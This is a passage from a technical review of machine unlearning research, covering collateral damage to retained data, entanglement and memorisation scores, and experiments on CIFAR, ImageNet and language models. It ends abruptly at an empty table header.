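where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $c$ depends on the step size, the number of steps and the forgotten example, but not on the retained one. Damage therefore grows with the square of the overlap, so a retained example with an overlap of 0.8 suffers 16 times as much as one with 0.2.

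The number of steps matters even more. Suppose the error on the forgotten example grows by 10% per step. At an overlap of 0.8, ten steps then add about 1.6 times the noise variance to the squared error, and twenty add about 21 times. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so the error keeps growing until someone stops the training.

#### The forget subspace

When the forget set has several examples, a retained example's overlap with each one separately is not enough to predict the damage. In a linear model, each training update on forgotten examples changes the weights by a weighted sum of their feature vectors. The set of all such sums is the forget subspace. These updates affect the model's output on a retained example only through the part of its feature vector that lies in this subspace, called its projection.

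Suppose the forgotten examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). Its overlap with each is a moderate 0.6, but its projection onto the forget subspace has a length of 0.85, so most of it lies in that subspace. Lowering both forgotten scores by 1 lowers the retained score by 1.2.

Dolgova and Stich prove this for random labelling in logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability. Apart from a general shrinkage caused by weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, the unlearned and retrained scores on a retained example differ only through its projection. They conclude that unlearning does more damage to examples closer to the forget set. But the length of the projection sets an upper limit on the damage, not its exact size. If the updates lowered one forgotten score by 1 and raised the other by 1, the score of the retained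 example above would not change.

If random labelling with weight decay runs long enough, every score drifts to zero and the model no longer favours any label for any input. Retraining would not have this effect, so stopping early is essential here too.

#### Protecting the retain set is not enough

The obvious fix is to train on the retain set during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich show that, as weight decay becomes negligible, training on the full retain set restores the unlearned model's agreement with a retrained model on every retained example, but not on new inputs that lie partly in the forget subspace.

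The two-example model shows how this can happen. Random labels are right half the time on average, so training on them pulls the forgotten example's score towards zero, the undecided point. Training on the retained example holds its score at 1. Together they lead to the weights (0, 1.67), the long edit from before. A new photograph with features (0.96, 0.28) is very similar to both examples. The original model scores it 1.05 and the retrained model scores it 0.94, but the unlearned model scores it only 0.47. Checking the retain set would not reveal this damage, because the retained example still scores 1.

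#### Half the couches

For an experiment, Dolgova and Stich trained a ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and removed half of the couch images. These are some of their results, as percentages of images labelled correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
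| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent is only 1.3 points below retraining in the first column, but the network lost a third of its accuracy on the couches it was supposed to retain. Its accuracy was similar on retained and deleted couches, at 66.6% and 68.6%, whereas retraining produces a gap of more than 50 points between the two groups. An average over all retained images hides this damage because retained couches make up only about 0.5% of the retain set.

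The way random labelling and SalUn were tuned may account for part of the damage they did. For each method, Dolgova and Stich considered the settings that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained couches and 90% on the whole retain set, and chose the one that forgot most. Gentler settings of random labelling and SalUn would presumably have done less harm, but they would probably also have forgotten less, and even with the chosen settings, accuracy on the deleted couches was well above the retrained model's 47.4%. If no setting met both limits, the researchers chose the one with the highest accuracy on the whole retain set. Gradient ascent's 66.6% on retained couches is below the first limit, so its setting was presumably chosen by this second rule, which is not based on forgetting.

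More generally, the harm was greater for images more similar to the forget set. When the researchers grouped retained and test images by how closely their embeddings resembled the forget set's average, the unlearned model differed most from a retrained one on the most similar groups. On MNIST, removing all the 9s did the most harm to the digits whose embeddings were closest to those of the 9s. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should LLMs Forget* that damage in language models is also concentrated near the forgotten data.

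### When balancing the two sets makes things worse

NegGrad+ and similar methods lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that when the two sets are correlated, these methods can move a model away from one retrained without the forget set, right from the start of unlearning.

In an extreme case of the analysis by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, a logistic regression trains on 100 identical examples, with a small penalty on large weights, and someone deletes ten of them. The average loss over the remaining 90 is the same function of the weights as before, so retraining gives exactly the original model. The method they analyse subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set. Because the examples are identical, the two averages cancel, leaving only the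 penalty, which pulls the weights to zero. The method therefore erases everything the model learned, even though leaving the model unchanged would have been perfect unlearning.

Giving the retain set more weight would prevent the cancellation here, but the subtraction would still move the model in a direction that retraining does not. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the retrained model and the descent-ascent solution can also lie on opposite sides of the original model when the examples are only partly correlated and the forget set is of certain sizes. In those cases, stopping early limits the harm but never makes the method better than leaving the model unchanged.

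At the other extreme, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size unlearns successfully when the training examples are nearly orthogonal. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) connects the two extremes by measuring how closely the gradients of retained and forgotten examples align, with high alignment leading to damage.

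### Where the linear results stop

The gradient formula holds for a deep network only while the step is small, because a larger step changes the gradients and the inner products between them. The inner products for all pairs of examples make up the neural tangent kernel. In an idealised network of infinite width, this kernel stays fixed during training and the linear theory applies. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) lists reasons why real networks depart from this theory, including learning new features and the randomness of training. *MUSO* (2024) cites earlier unlearning work in which the outputs of a linearised network did not closely match those of the real network, so the researchers had to rescale the weight changes.

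High overlap makes a linear approximation less reliable because unlearning then requires a larger edit to the weights. The edit that sets a forgotten example's score to zero without changing a retained example's score is about seven times as long at an overlap of 0.99 as at zero. Block and colleagues use the same approximation to find edits that leave the model's outputs on the retain set unchanged, and they add a penalty on large edits because the approximation is accurate only close to the original weights.

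Damage may also spread less in real networks than in a linear model applied to raw inputs. In a linear model, an update on (1, 0) changes the score on (10, 0) ten times as much as the score on (1, 0), even though the two inputs are far apart. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) describes non-linear classifiers in which an update on one input mainly affects inputs close to it. For example, an update on an Egyptian cat would change the prediction for a Persian cat much more than an update on a German shepherd would change the prediction for a lorry.

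Unlearning can also move a non-linear model to a worse boundary that fine-tuning can't undo. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues showed this using a curved model with two weights and 14 points, six negative and eight positive. The best boundary misclassifies one negative point. Four of the positive points sit at the same spot, and two of them must be deleted. Raising the loss on those two cancels the effect of lowering it on the two that stay, so the method behaves as if all four had been deleted. The boundary moves to classify the negative point correctly, but it now misclassifies the two positives left at that spot. Retraining would have kept the old boundary. Fine-tuning on the retain set does not restore it, because the new boundary is a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

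A more basic limit of linear theory is that it takes the features as given, whereas deleting training data can change which features a deep network learns. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data can cause such a change. In the paper's construction, one input, the shortcut, predicts the label everywhere. The product of two other inputs also predicts the label in most of the data, but predicts the opposite label in a small group. The inputs are scaled so that this group exactly cancels the product's correlation with the label in the rest of the data. A simple non-linear model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. When retrained without the small group, it learns the product, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison.

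Matching the retrained model then requires learning something new as well as removing something old. Random labelling fails to do this, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. If the small group is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the product feature. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. The exact cancellation is contrived, since at 1% the small group's values for the two inputs must be about ten times as large as those in the rest of the data. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

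Block and colleagues produced a less subtle case with coloured pictures of the digits 0 and 1. Each digit had its own colour in the retain set, while the forget set contained digits in the wrong colour. A network trained on everything has to use shape, but one retrained without the mismatched digits can rely on colour alone, which is easier to learn. The researchers gave each unlearning method 1% of the retain set and ten passes over the data, then measured how often the network classified by colour. The median over five trials was 50% for gradient ascent and 76% for fine-tuning, but NegGrad+ reached 100%, so an approximate method can sometimes switch the network from shape to colour.

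## Does entanglement between forget and retain data make unlearning harder?

In a linear model, an edit made for one example affects other examples in proportion to their overlap with it. A real forget set may contain thousands of examples, each similar to some retained examples and unlike many others. Testing whether overlap makes unlearning harder in practice therefore requires a way to score the overlap between two datasets. Zhao and colleagues proposed such a score in 2024 and ran the first systematic test.

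### The entanglement score

The score uses the embeddings that the original network assigns to the training images at the layer before the classifier. Write $\phi_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $D_r$ and $D_f$ for the retain and forget sets, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ for their mean embeddings, and $\mu$ for the mean of all the training data. The entanglement score is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

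The numerator adds up how widely each set spreads around its own mean, and the denominator is larger when the two means are further apart. The score is therefore high when the sets are broad compared with the gap between their means. Zhao and colleagues adapted the formula from *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (2020), which uses a similar ratio to measure how well a network separates classes.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. If the retained images are at 10 and 12 and the forgotten ones at 0 and 2, the means are 11 and 1, and the overall mean is 6. Each set has a variance of 1, and each mean is 5 away from the overall mean, so the score is (1 + 1)/25 = 0.08. If the retained images are at 0 and 4 and the forgotten ones at 1 and 5, the means are 2 and 3. Each set now has a variance of 4, and each mean is only 0.5 from the overall mean, so the score is (4 + 4)/0.25 = 32.

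### Three forget sets

The formula can be used to score a forget set, but not to build one with a chosen score. So Zhao and colleagues ranked all 45,000 training images by the distance of their embeddings from the overall mean and used the 3,000 furthest as the low-entanglement forget set. They took two more sets of 3,000 from further down the ranking, at positions that gave clearly higher scores. The three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100.

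To judge the unlearned networks, they used the tug-of-war metric. Let $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ be the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks on the forget, retain and test data. Then

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t).$$

A network that matches retraining on all three measures gets a score of 1. After SalUn on the high-entanglement set, for example, the differences from retraining were 0.366, 0.0003 and 0.024, which gives a score of about 0.62. The metric penalizes forgetting too much and too little equally.

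These are the tug-of-war scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SCRUB, a method from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains the network to match its original outputs on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set.

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
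| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse as entanglement rose. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset on which Zhao and colleagues tested two networks.

The relabelling methods, SalUn and random labels, did worst on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model also applies the wrong labels to retained images with similar embeddings. The ranking was less clear on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where SalUn scored slightly better than gradient ascent on the high-entanglement sets.

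### Why the scores fell

The first row of the table is a problem for this interpretation. A network that nobody has changed can't have suffered any collateral damage, yet its score fell from 0.944 to 0.759. It labelled every forgotten image correctly in all three sets, so the drop came from the retrained network it was compared with:

| CIFAR-10 | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
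| Mean memorisation score of the forget set | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.390 |
| Forget accuracy: retraining | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| Forget accuracy: SalUn | 88.4% | 68.0% | 40.7% |
| Forget accuracy: random labels | 81.1% | 73.9% | 31.7% |
| Retain accuracy: SalUn | 91.4% | 96.2% | 99.97% |
| Retain accuracy: random labels | 95.4% | 92.2% | 91.9% |

Ranking images by distance from the centre also ranked them by how typical they were. The network probably embeds easily recognised images far from the centre, in the direction of their class, and ambiguous images near it. The high-entanglement set therefore contained many more images that the network had memorised, which a retrained network often gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues found in a separate experiment that most unlearning methods also do worse on highly memorised images, so we can't tell from these three sets whether entanglement or memorisation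 made unlearning harder.

The SalUn figures also fit poorly with the idea that wrong labels spread to neighbours. On the high-entanglement set, SalUn kept 99.97% accuracy on the retain set, mislabelling only about 14 of the 42,000 retained images. Most of its lost score came from forgetting too much, as its accuracy on the forget set was 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for the retrained network. Its retain accuracy was lowest on the least entangled set. Retain accuracy could still hide some damage, because SalUn trains on the retained images and can correct its mistakes on them. Dolgova and Stich showed that such training may not protect new images, and SalUn's test accuracy was 2.4 points below the retrained network's.

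Random labelling fits the explanation better, since it mislabelled about 8% of the retained images in the high-entanglement case. But it also mislabelled nearly 5% in the low-entanglement case, and the results don't show whether the mislabelled images were close to the forget set.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, propose reporting damage separately for an "adjacent" part of the retain set and a "remote" part. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories of five. If a network learns the broader categories and must forget one class, the other four classes in the same category are adjacent and the rest are remote. The split would expose local damage like the damage Dolgova and Stich found among the retained couches.

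### Problems with the entanglement score

The score has no upper limit, because the formula's denominator approaches zero as the two means come together. The means are very close when the forget set is a random sample, the most ordinary kind. The mean of 3,000 random images differs from the mean of the other 42,000 only by chance, and the expected squared distance between the means is the variance of the embeddings divided by 2,800. This gives a score of roughly 13,000. The "high" set scored 1,612, so it was far less entangled than a random set of the same size would have been.

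The score also depends on the size of the forget set. The mean of a smaller random sample is less stable, so a random set of 300 images would score only about 1,200, even though its images would be just as mixed with the rest.

A high entanglement score also doesn't always mean that unlearning is hard. Zhao and colleagues measured a score of 21,134 for the 3,000 least memorised CIFAR-10 images, about 13 times that of the high-entanglement set. Yet leaving the network unchanged gave a tug-of-war score of 0.988 on those images, because a network retrained without them also labels almost all of them correctly.

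Comparing entanglement scores between datasets is equally unreliable. The low-entanglement set from CIFAR-100 had a lower score (964) than the medium-entanglement set from CIFAR-10 (1,077). But by the tug-of-war metric, the unchanged network was further from the retrained one for the CIFAR-100 set (0.836) than for the CIFAR-10 set (0.928).

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, object that averaging the embeddings may fail to capture entanglement. For example, if the retained images were at 4 and 6 and the forgotten ones at 0 and 10, both sets would have a mean of 5 and the score would be infinite. Yet the sets would not intermingle, since every forgotten image would be outside the range of the retained ones.

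Zhao and colleagues checked their score against maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a more general measure that can detect differences between two sets of points even when their means coincide. A higher MMD means the sets are more distinct. On CIFAR-10, MMD fell from 0.052 to 0.028 between the low- and high-entanglement sets, as expected. On CIFAR-100, it fell by less than 0.1% while the entanglement score rose fourfold, which is only weak support for the score.

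The formula doesn't use labels either, so an ordinary tabby and a tabby mislabelled "horse" contribute equally to the score if they are in the same position. Yet only the mislabelled one is hard to unlearn when the goal is to match a model retrained without it.

### Other ways to vary the data

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, varied the similarity between the forget and retain sets by changing the mix of classes in the forget set, rather than by ranking images by distance. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and started with a forget set that contained a whole class, so no retained image belonged to that class. They then replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100% of the forget set with images drawn at random from the rest of the data. At 100%, the forget set was a random sample of all the classes.

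They measured difficulty by the inner product of the average gradients on the forget and retain sets, which determines how much a small edit for one set affects the other. It rose with the share of random images, with a correlation of about 0.99. All the methods they tested did worse as the share rose. At 75%, gradient ascent raised the loss on both sets, while fine-tuning and SCRUB lowered it on both. At 100%, even the method that Chen and colleagues designed for hard cases could not raise the loss on one set without raising it on the other.

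These results are about forced forgetting, because Chen and colleagues count a higher loss on the forget set as success. But a network retrained without a random sample still labels most of that sample correctly, so the mixed sets are harder to unlearn if the aim is to make the network fail on them, and probably easier if the aim is to match retraining.

They also tested a language model, Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The inner product was about 50% larger when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten text. Most methods performed poorly with or without the paraphrases.

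Studies of individual examples give the idea less support. Rizwan and colleagues unlearned single images from three datasets, using gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. They expected images more densely surrounded by retained data to be harder to unlearn, but their density estimates showed no clear relationship with difficulty. However, they measured harm by the average effect on test or retained data, which might not change much even if unlearning an image badly disturbed a few close neighbours.

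Entanglement among the forgotten items themselves may make unlearning easier. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact in a language model was connected to other facts. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between connectedness and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes to the model's outputs, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of topic and model, averaging between −0.14 and −0.25. The proposed explanation is that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. Shared weights, which also spread harm to retained data, could therefore speed up forgetting when a fact's neighbours are being forgotten too.

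### When damage is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues also worked out when a single small step must raise the retain loss. This depends on the angle between the average forget and retain gradients and on how much the step must raise the forget loss. Suppose it must raise the forget loss by half the maximum possible for a step of its length. If the cosine of the angle is above about 0.87, every such step also raises the retain loss. If the cosine is lower, some steps avoid this. Requiring less forgetting moves the threshold closer to 1.

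Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, prove a similar limit for methods that delete the same directions from every embedding. Suppose the forgotten classes differ from one another along a single direction, and the weights that produce the "dog" score point at 60 degrees to it. If embeddings spread equally in all directions, deleting that direction changes the dog scores by a mean squared amount equal to $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$ of their own mean square. This kind of calculation predicted the measured harm in tests on images of objects and faces and recordings of speakers. The limit does not apply to methods that edit an embedding only if the input looks like a forgotten class, so overlap makes damage unavoidable for some types of edit but not all.

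Image generators show a similar pattern. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied removing concepts such as "dog" from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They defined overlap as the share of a concept's region of activations that other concepts also occupy. They estimated it without relying on means, by counting how many of the concept's activations are close to those of a neighbouring concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog".

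STEREO, an aggressive removal method, nearly eliminated the target concepts but also harmed their neighbours. Its score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 32.0 when it removed castles and only 1.8 when it removed dogs. Gentler methods preserved the neighbours but did not fully remove the target. SEOT, for example, scored 85.1 for preservation, but the target still appeared in 24.5% of cases when the prompt hinted at it without naming it. None of the thirteen methods tested achieved both strong removal and strong preservation.

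Wang and colleagues also prove that the minimum damage grows in proportion to the overlap. They assume that removing a concept must shift every activation in its region, including those of neighbouring concepts. Much of the conclusion follows directly from this assumption, which might not hold for a method that could distinguish dog prompts from wolf prompts by other means.

### Changing the model instead of the data

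Dogs and castles differ in more than their overlap with other concepts, just as the three CIFAR-10 sets also differed in how typical their images were. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) avoided these confounds by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changing only the model.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article that an automatic classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the training text. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science formed an adjacent set. Articles on all other topics, such as history and geography, formed the retain set.

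#### How selective gradient masking works

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to control how separate biology was from other topics. This training method, from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), reserves a small part of the model for one topic. The model was a stack of 16 blocks, each with 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 4,096 hidden units. They reserved one head and 64 hidden units in each block as a "biology subnetwork".

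The training rule then depends on the article:

| Article | Change to normal training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the subnetwork | Biology subnetwork only |
| A random 10% of all other articles | Switch the subnetwork off while the model predicts the text | All weights outside the subnetwork |
| The other 90% | None | All |

When the model trains on an article about mitochondria, for instance, it uses all its weights to predict the text, but training updates only the biology subnetwork. When it trains on an article about medieval castles from the random 10%, the rest of the model predicts the text without the subnetwork, so it learns not to depend on the subnetwork for other topics.

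Shilov and colleagues designed the method so that developers could delete the subnetwork after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it and used masking only to produce models with different degrees of separation. They trained one model without masking and five with masking in the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps.

They kept the masked steps together at the end because scattering even a few throughout training would have separated biology too much. This happens because of absorption, an effect described in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the general approach. Once part of a network specialises in a topic, it also tends to learn from unlabelled text on that topic. Shilov and colleagues observed that unlabelled examples of the target topic mainly changed the reserved weights.

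#### Checking the separation

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations on 1,024 test passages, averaging the activations over each passage. They used three measures:

- the entanglement score;
- the MMD measure that Zhao and colleagues had used as a check;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of points onto a random line, pairs them in order along it and averages the squared distances between pairs, then repeats this for 512 lines.

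In the one-number examples above, the Wasserstein calculation gives 100 for the well-separated sets, where 10 is paired with 0 and 12 with 2, and 1 for the entangled sets. The researchers reported each result relative to the unmasked model, which avoids comparing raw entanglement scores across dataset pairs.

By all three measures, biology moved further from the retain set as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which split the six models into three that were more entangled and three that were less. As a control, the researchers measured the distance between the retain and adjacent sets, which masking treats identically. That distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers again suspect absorption, since articles on medicine contain a good deal of biology.

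#### What happened when they unlearned biology

They applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text while lowering it on the retain set, and concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation uses no biology text. It trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values. RMU scrambles the activations for biology text at one layer.

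For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds each. They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the loss on biology, where the probability a model gives the correct next token has fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier value on average. They measured the damage as the increase in loss on the other text. Both increases are relative to the same model before unlearning.

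| Method | Retain cost of the least entangled models, compared with the unmasked model | Results on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower; standard errors overlap | Same order; standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. The unmasked model lost the most performance on the retain data at every level of forgetting, and the models split into the same two groups as they did on the separation measures. The result also held on the adjacent topics, which are a harder test because none of the methods trained on that text to preserve performance on it.

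For weight divergence regularisation, the averages show the same trend, but the errors overlap, so the difference is uncertain. For RMU, the ratio is large, but the values being compared are very small, about a hundredth of those for weight divergence regularisation. The model with 20% masking is also an exception under RMU, because it did about as well as the three least entangled models even though the separation measures place it in the more entangled group.

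#### What else masking might have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may alter other properties of the model. The most obvious of these is location, since masking pushes knowledge of biology into a small, fixed group of weights. This could reduce the damage even if the activations for biology and other topics remained mixed. They treat location and entanglement as separate properties, but their experiment changes both. They also measured separation only at the final layer, whereas RMU edited the fifth to seventh of the 16 layers.

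The models' starting points also differed. In the most heavily masked model, biology articles could change only the small subnetwork, so that model may have had less biology knowledge before unlearning. If so, a 0.4 increase in loss would not correspond to the same amount of forgetting in every model. The five seeds don't account for these differences because they repeat only the unlearning, not the original training. Since only one model was trained at each level of masking, chance differences between training runs could explain an exception like the one at 20%.

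Despite these limitations, the experiment is better evidence than the comparisons between forget sets that entanglement causes collateral damage, because a difference in the data can't explain the result. A useful control would be to reserve the subnetwork for an unrelated topic, such as geography, and then unlearn biology. If the damage fell by as much as before, the benefit would come from masking in general, not from separating biology from the rest.

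## Are memorised examples harder or easier to unlearn than typical ones?

Zhao and colleagues built CIFAR-10 forget sets with different degrees of entanglement, but the more entangled sets also contained more memorised images, so either factor could have made unlearning harder. They tested memorisation in a separate experiment and concluded that highly memorised examples are harder to unlearn. Wei-Kai Chang and Rajiv Khanna argued in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) that memorisation makes forgetting easier. Both conclusions can be right because the two studies measure different things.

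### Forget sets sorted by memorisation score

Zhao and colleagues computed a memorisation score for every training image and made three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with the lowest scores, the scores closest to 0.5, and the highest scores. These are the tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10, where 1 means matching the retrained network:

| Method | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
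| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Most methods did worse as memorisation rose, but the two relabelling methods did best on the most memorised images. The accuracy of each network on its forget set explains both patterns:

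| Method | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| No unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2% | 82.9% | 45.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 98.3% | 88.1% | 48.4% |
| SCRUB | 99.9% | 69.4% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | 81.3% | 51.1% | 32.3% |
| Random labels | 86.7% | 36.2% | 22.7% |

The retrained network still classifies nearly all the typical images correctly, as their low memorisation scores suggest. But each score measures the effect of removing only that image. Suppose a dataset contains twenty photographs of one odd-looking cat. Each may have a low score because the network can learn to recognise it from the other nineteen, yet a network retrained without any of the twenty might not recognise the cat. On CIFAR-10, the 99.7% accuracy on the 3,000 removed images shows that enough similar images remained.

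Accuracy on the most memorised images has to fall from 100% to 23.4%, and most methods stopped well short of that. SalUn and random labelling lower accuracy sharply in every group, which helps only on images that the retrained network also gets wrong. On the least memorised images, SalUn's accuracy was 18 points too low. A membership inference attack then judged 96% of those images to be outside the training set, compared with 1% after retraining.

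The advantage of relabelling on memorised images did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where SalUn's score fell from 0.964 on the least memorised images to 0.538 on the most memorised. The retrained network labelled only 2.6% of the most memorised images correctly, so even an aggressive method could forget too little. SalUn left accuracy on these images at 33.6% and also reduced accuracy on the retained data to 88%.

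In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, with about 5% of the training data in each forget set. On a scale where matching retraining scores 100, SalUn scored 95.0 on the least memorised images and 45.0 on the most memorised. A version of NegGrad+ dropped less, from 88.5 to 78.8. Their CIFAR-100 results were mixed, with SalUn and random labelling doing best on the middle group. Their score rises when a network forgets more than the retrained one, while that of Zhao and colleagues falls, so the scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

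### The argument that memorisation makes forgetting easier

Chang and Khanna start with a trained network whose weights are at an optimum, where no small change lowers the training loss. They ask whether unlearning moves the weights away from this optimum or the weights return to it.

The answer depends on curvature, which describes how sharply an example's loss rises as the weights move away from the optimum in each direction. The curvature of example $i$ is a matrix, $H_i$, called the Hessian. Write $w_k$ for the displacement of the weights from the optimum after $k$ steps, and $\bar H_r$ and $\bar H_f$ for the average curvature of the retained and forgotten examples in the current batch. Close to the optimum, NegGrad+ follows the rule

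$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\bar H_r w_k - \alpha\,\bar H_f w_k\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight given to forgetting. The retain term pulls the weights back towards the optimum, and the forget term pushes them away. If both sets have the same curved directions, the two terms work against each other and the weights may never leave. If the directions differ, the retain term does little to stop the weights from moving in directions that affect only the forget set.

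Randomness from the batches can also drive the weights away. Every batch moves the weights in much the same way when the loss curves in similar directions for all examples. Otherwise, the updates vary from batch to batch, and the variation can build up until the weights escape.

#### Measuring coherence

Chang and Khanna use "coherence" for how far the curvatures of different examples align. For two examples, they compute

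$$S_{ij} = \lVert H_i^{1/2} H_j^{1/2} \rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is zero if the curved directions of the two examples are at right angles. In a linear model with squared error and feature vectors of length 1, it is proportional to the size of their overlap.

The coherence of a dataset is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these values, divided by the largest curvature of any single example. For two examples in the linear model, coherence equals 1 plus the size of their overlap, so it ranges from 1 when they are at right angles to 2 when they are identical. For unlearning, Chang and Khanna pair retained examples with forgotten ones, combine the curvatures within each pair, and apply the same calculation to the pairs.

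They prove that the weights escape when the largest average curvature of these pairs exceeds a threshold proportional to the coherence. More coherent data therefore need sharper curvature before unlearning can make the weights escape. Larger steps lower the threshold, and smaller batches also lower it by adding randomness.

In a simulation with 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, the weights escaped the optimum close to where the theory predicted. But Chang and Khanna gave both sets identical curvatures, so any movement of the weights away from the optimum raised the average loss equally on both. The simulation therefore tests when weights leave an optimum, but not whether they can do so without harming the retained data.

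### Signal, noise and memorisation

To connect coherence with memorisation, Chang and Khanna use artificial data in which each input has two halves. One half contains a signal that is the same for every example except for its sign, which gives the label. The other half is random noise unique to that example. A small two-layer network can classify all the examples by the signal if the signal is strong, but fits its training set by memorising the noise if the signal is weak.

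The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of the noise vector. With 400 numbers in each half and a noise variance of 1, a noise vector has a length of about 20, so a signal of length 2 gives a ratio of 0.1. Two such noise vectors are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of 0.05. Examples that the network has memorised by their noise should therefore share little curvature. This low coherence makes it easier for the weights to escape.

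The formal proof is weaker than this intuition. Coherence is a ratio, and Chang and Khanna divide an upper bound on its numerator by an upper bound on its denominator, which does not bound the ratio. Their results for very strong and very weak signals also differ by at most a factor of two, and their notation ignores constant factors. The claim therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained the small network on 50 examples and then unlearned half of them, varying the signal strength and the input length. The forget loss rose most in the settings with low training loss but high test error, which is a sign of memorisation.

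The second experiment used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Chang and Khanna added random noise to the images, with a variance of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, expecting networks to memorise more when the images were noisier. They then unlearned a tenth of the training set with NegGrad+. The table gives the mean forget loss and its standard deviation:

| Step | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.3 | Variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
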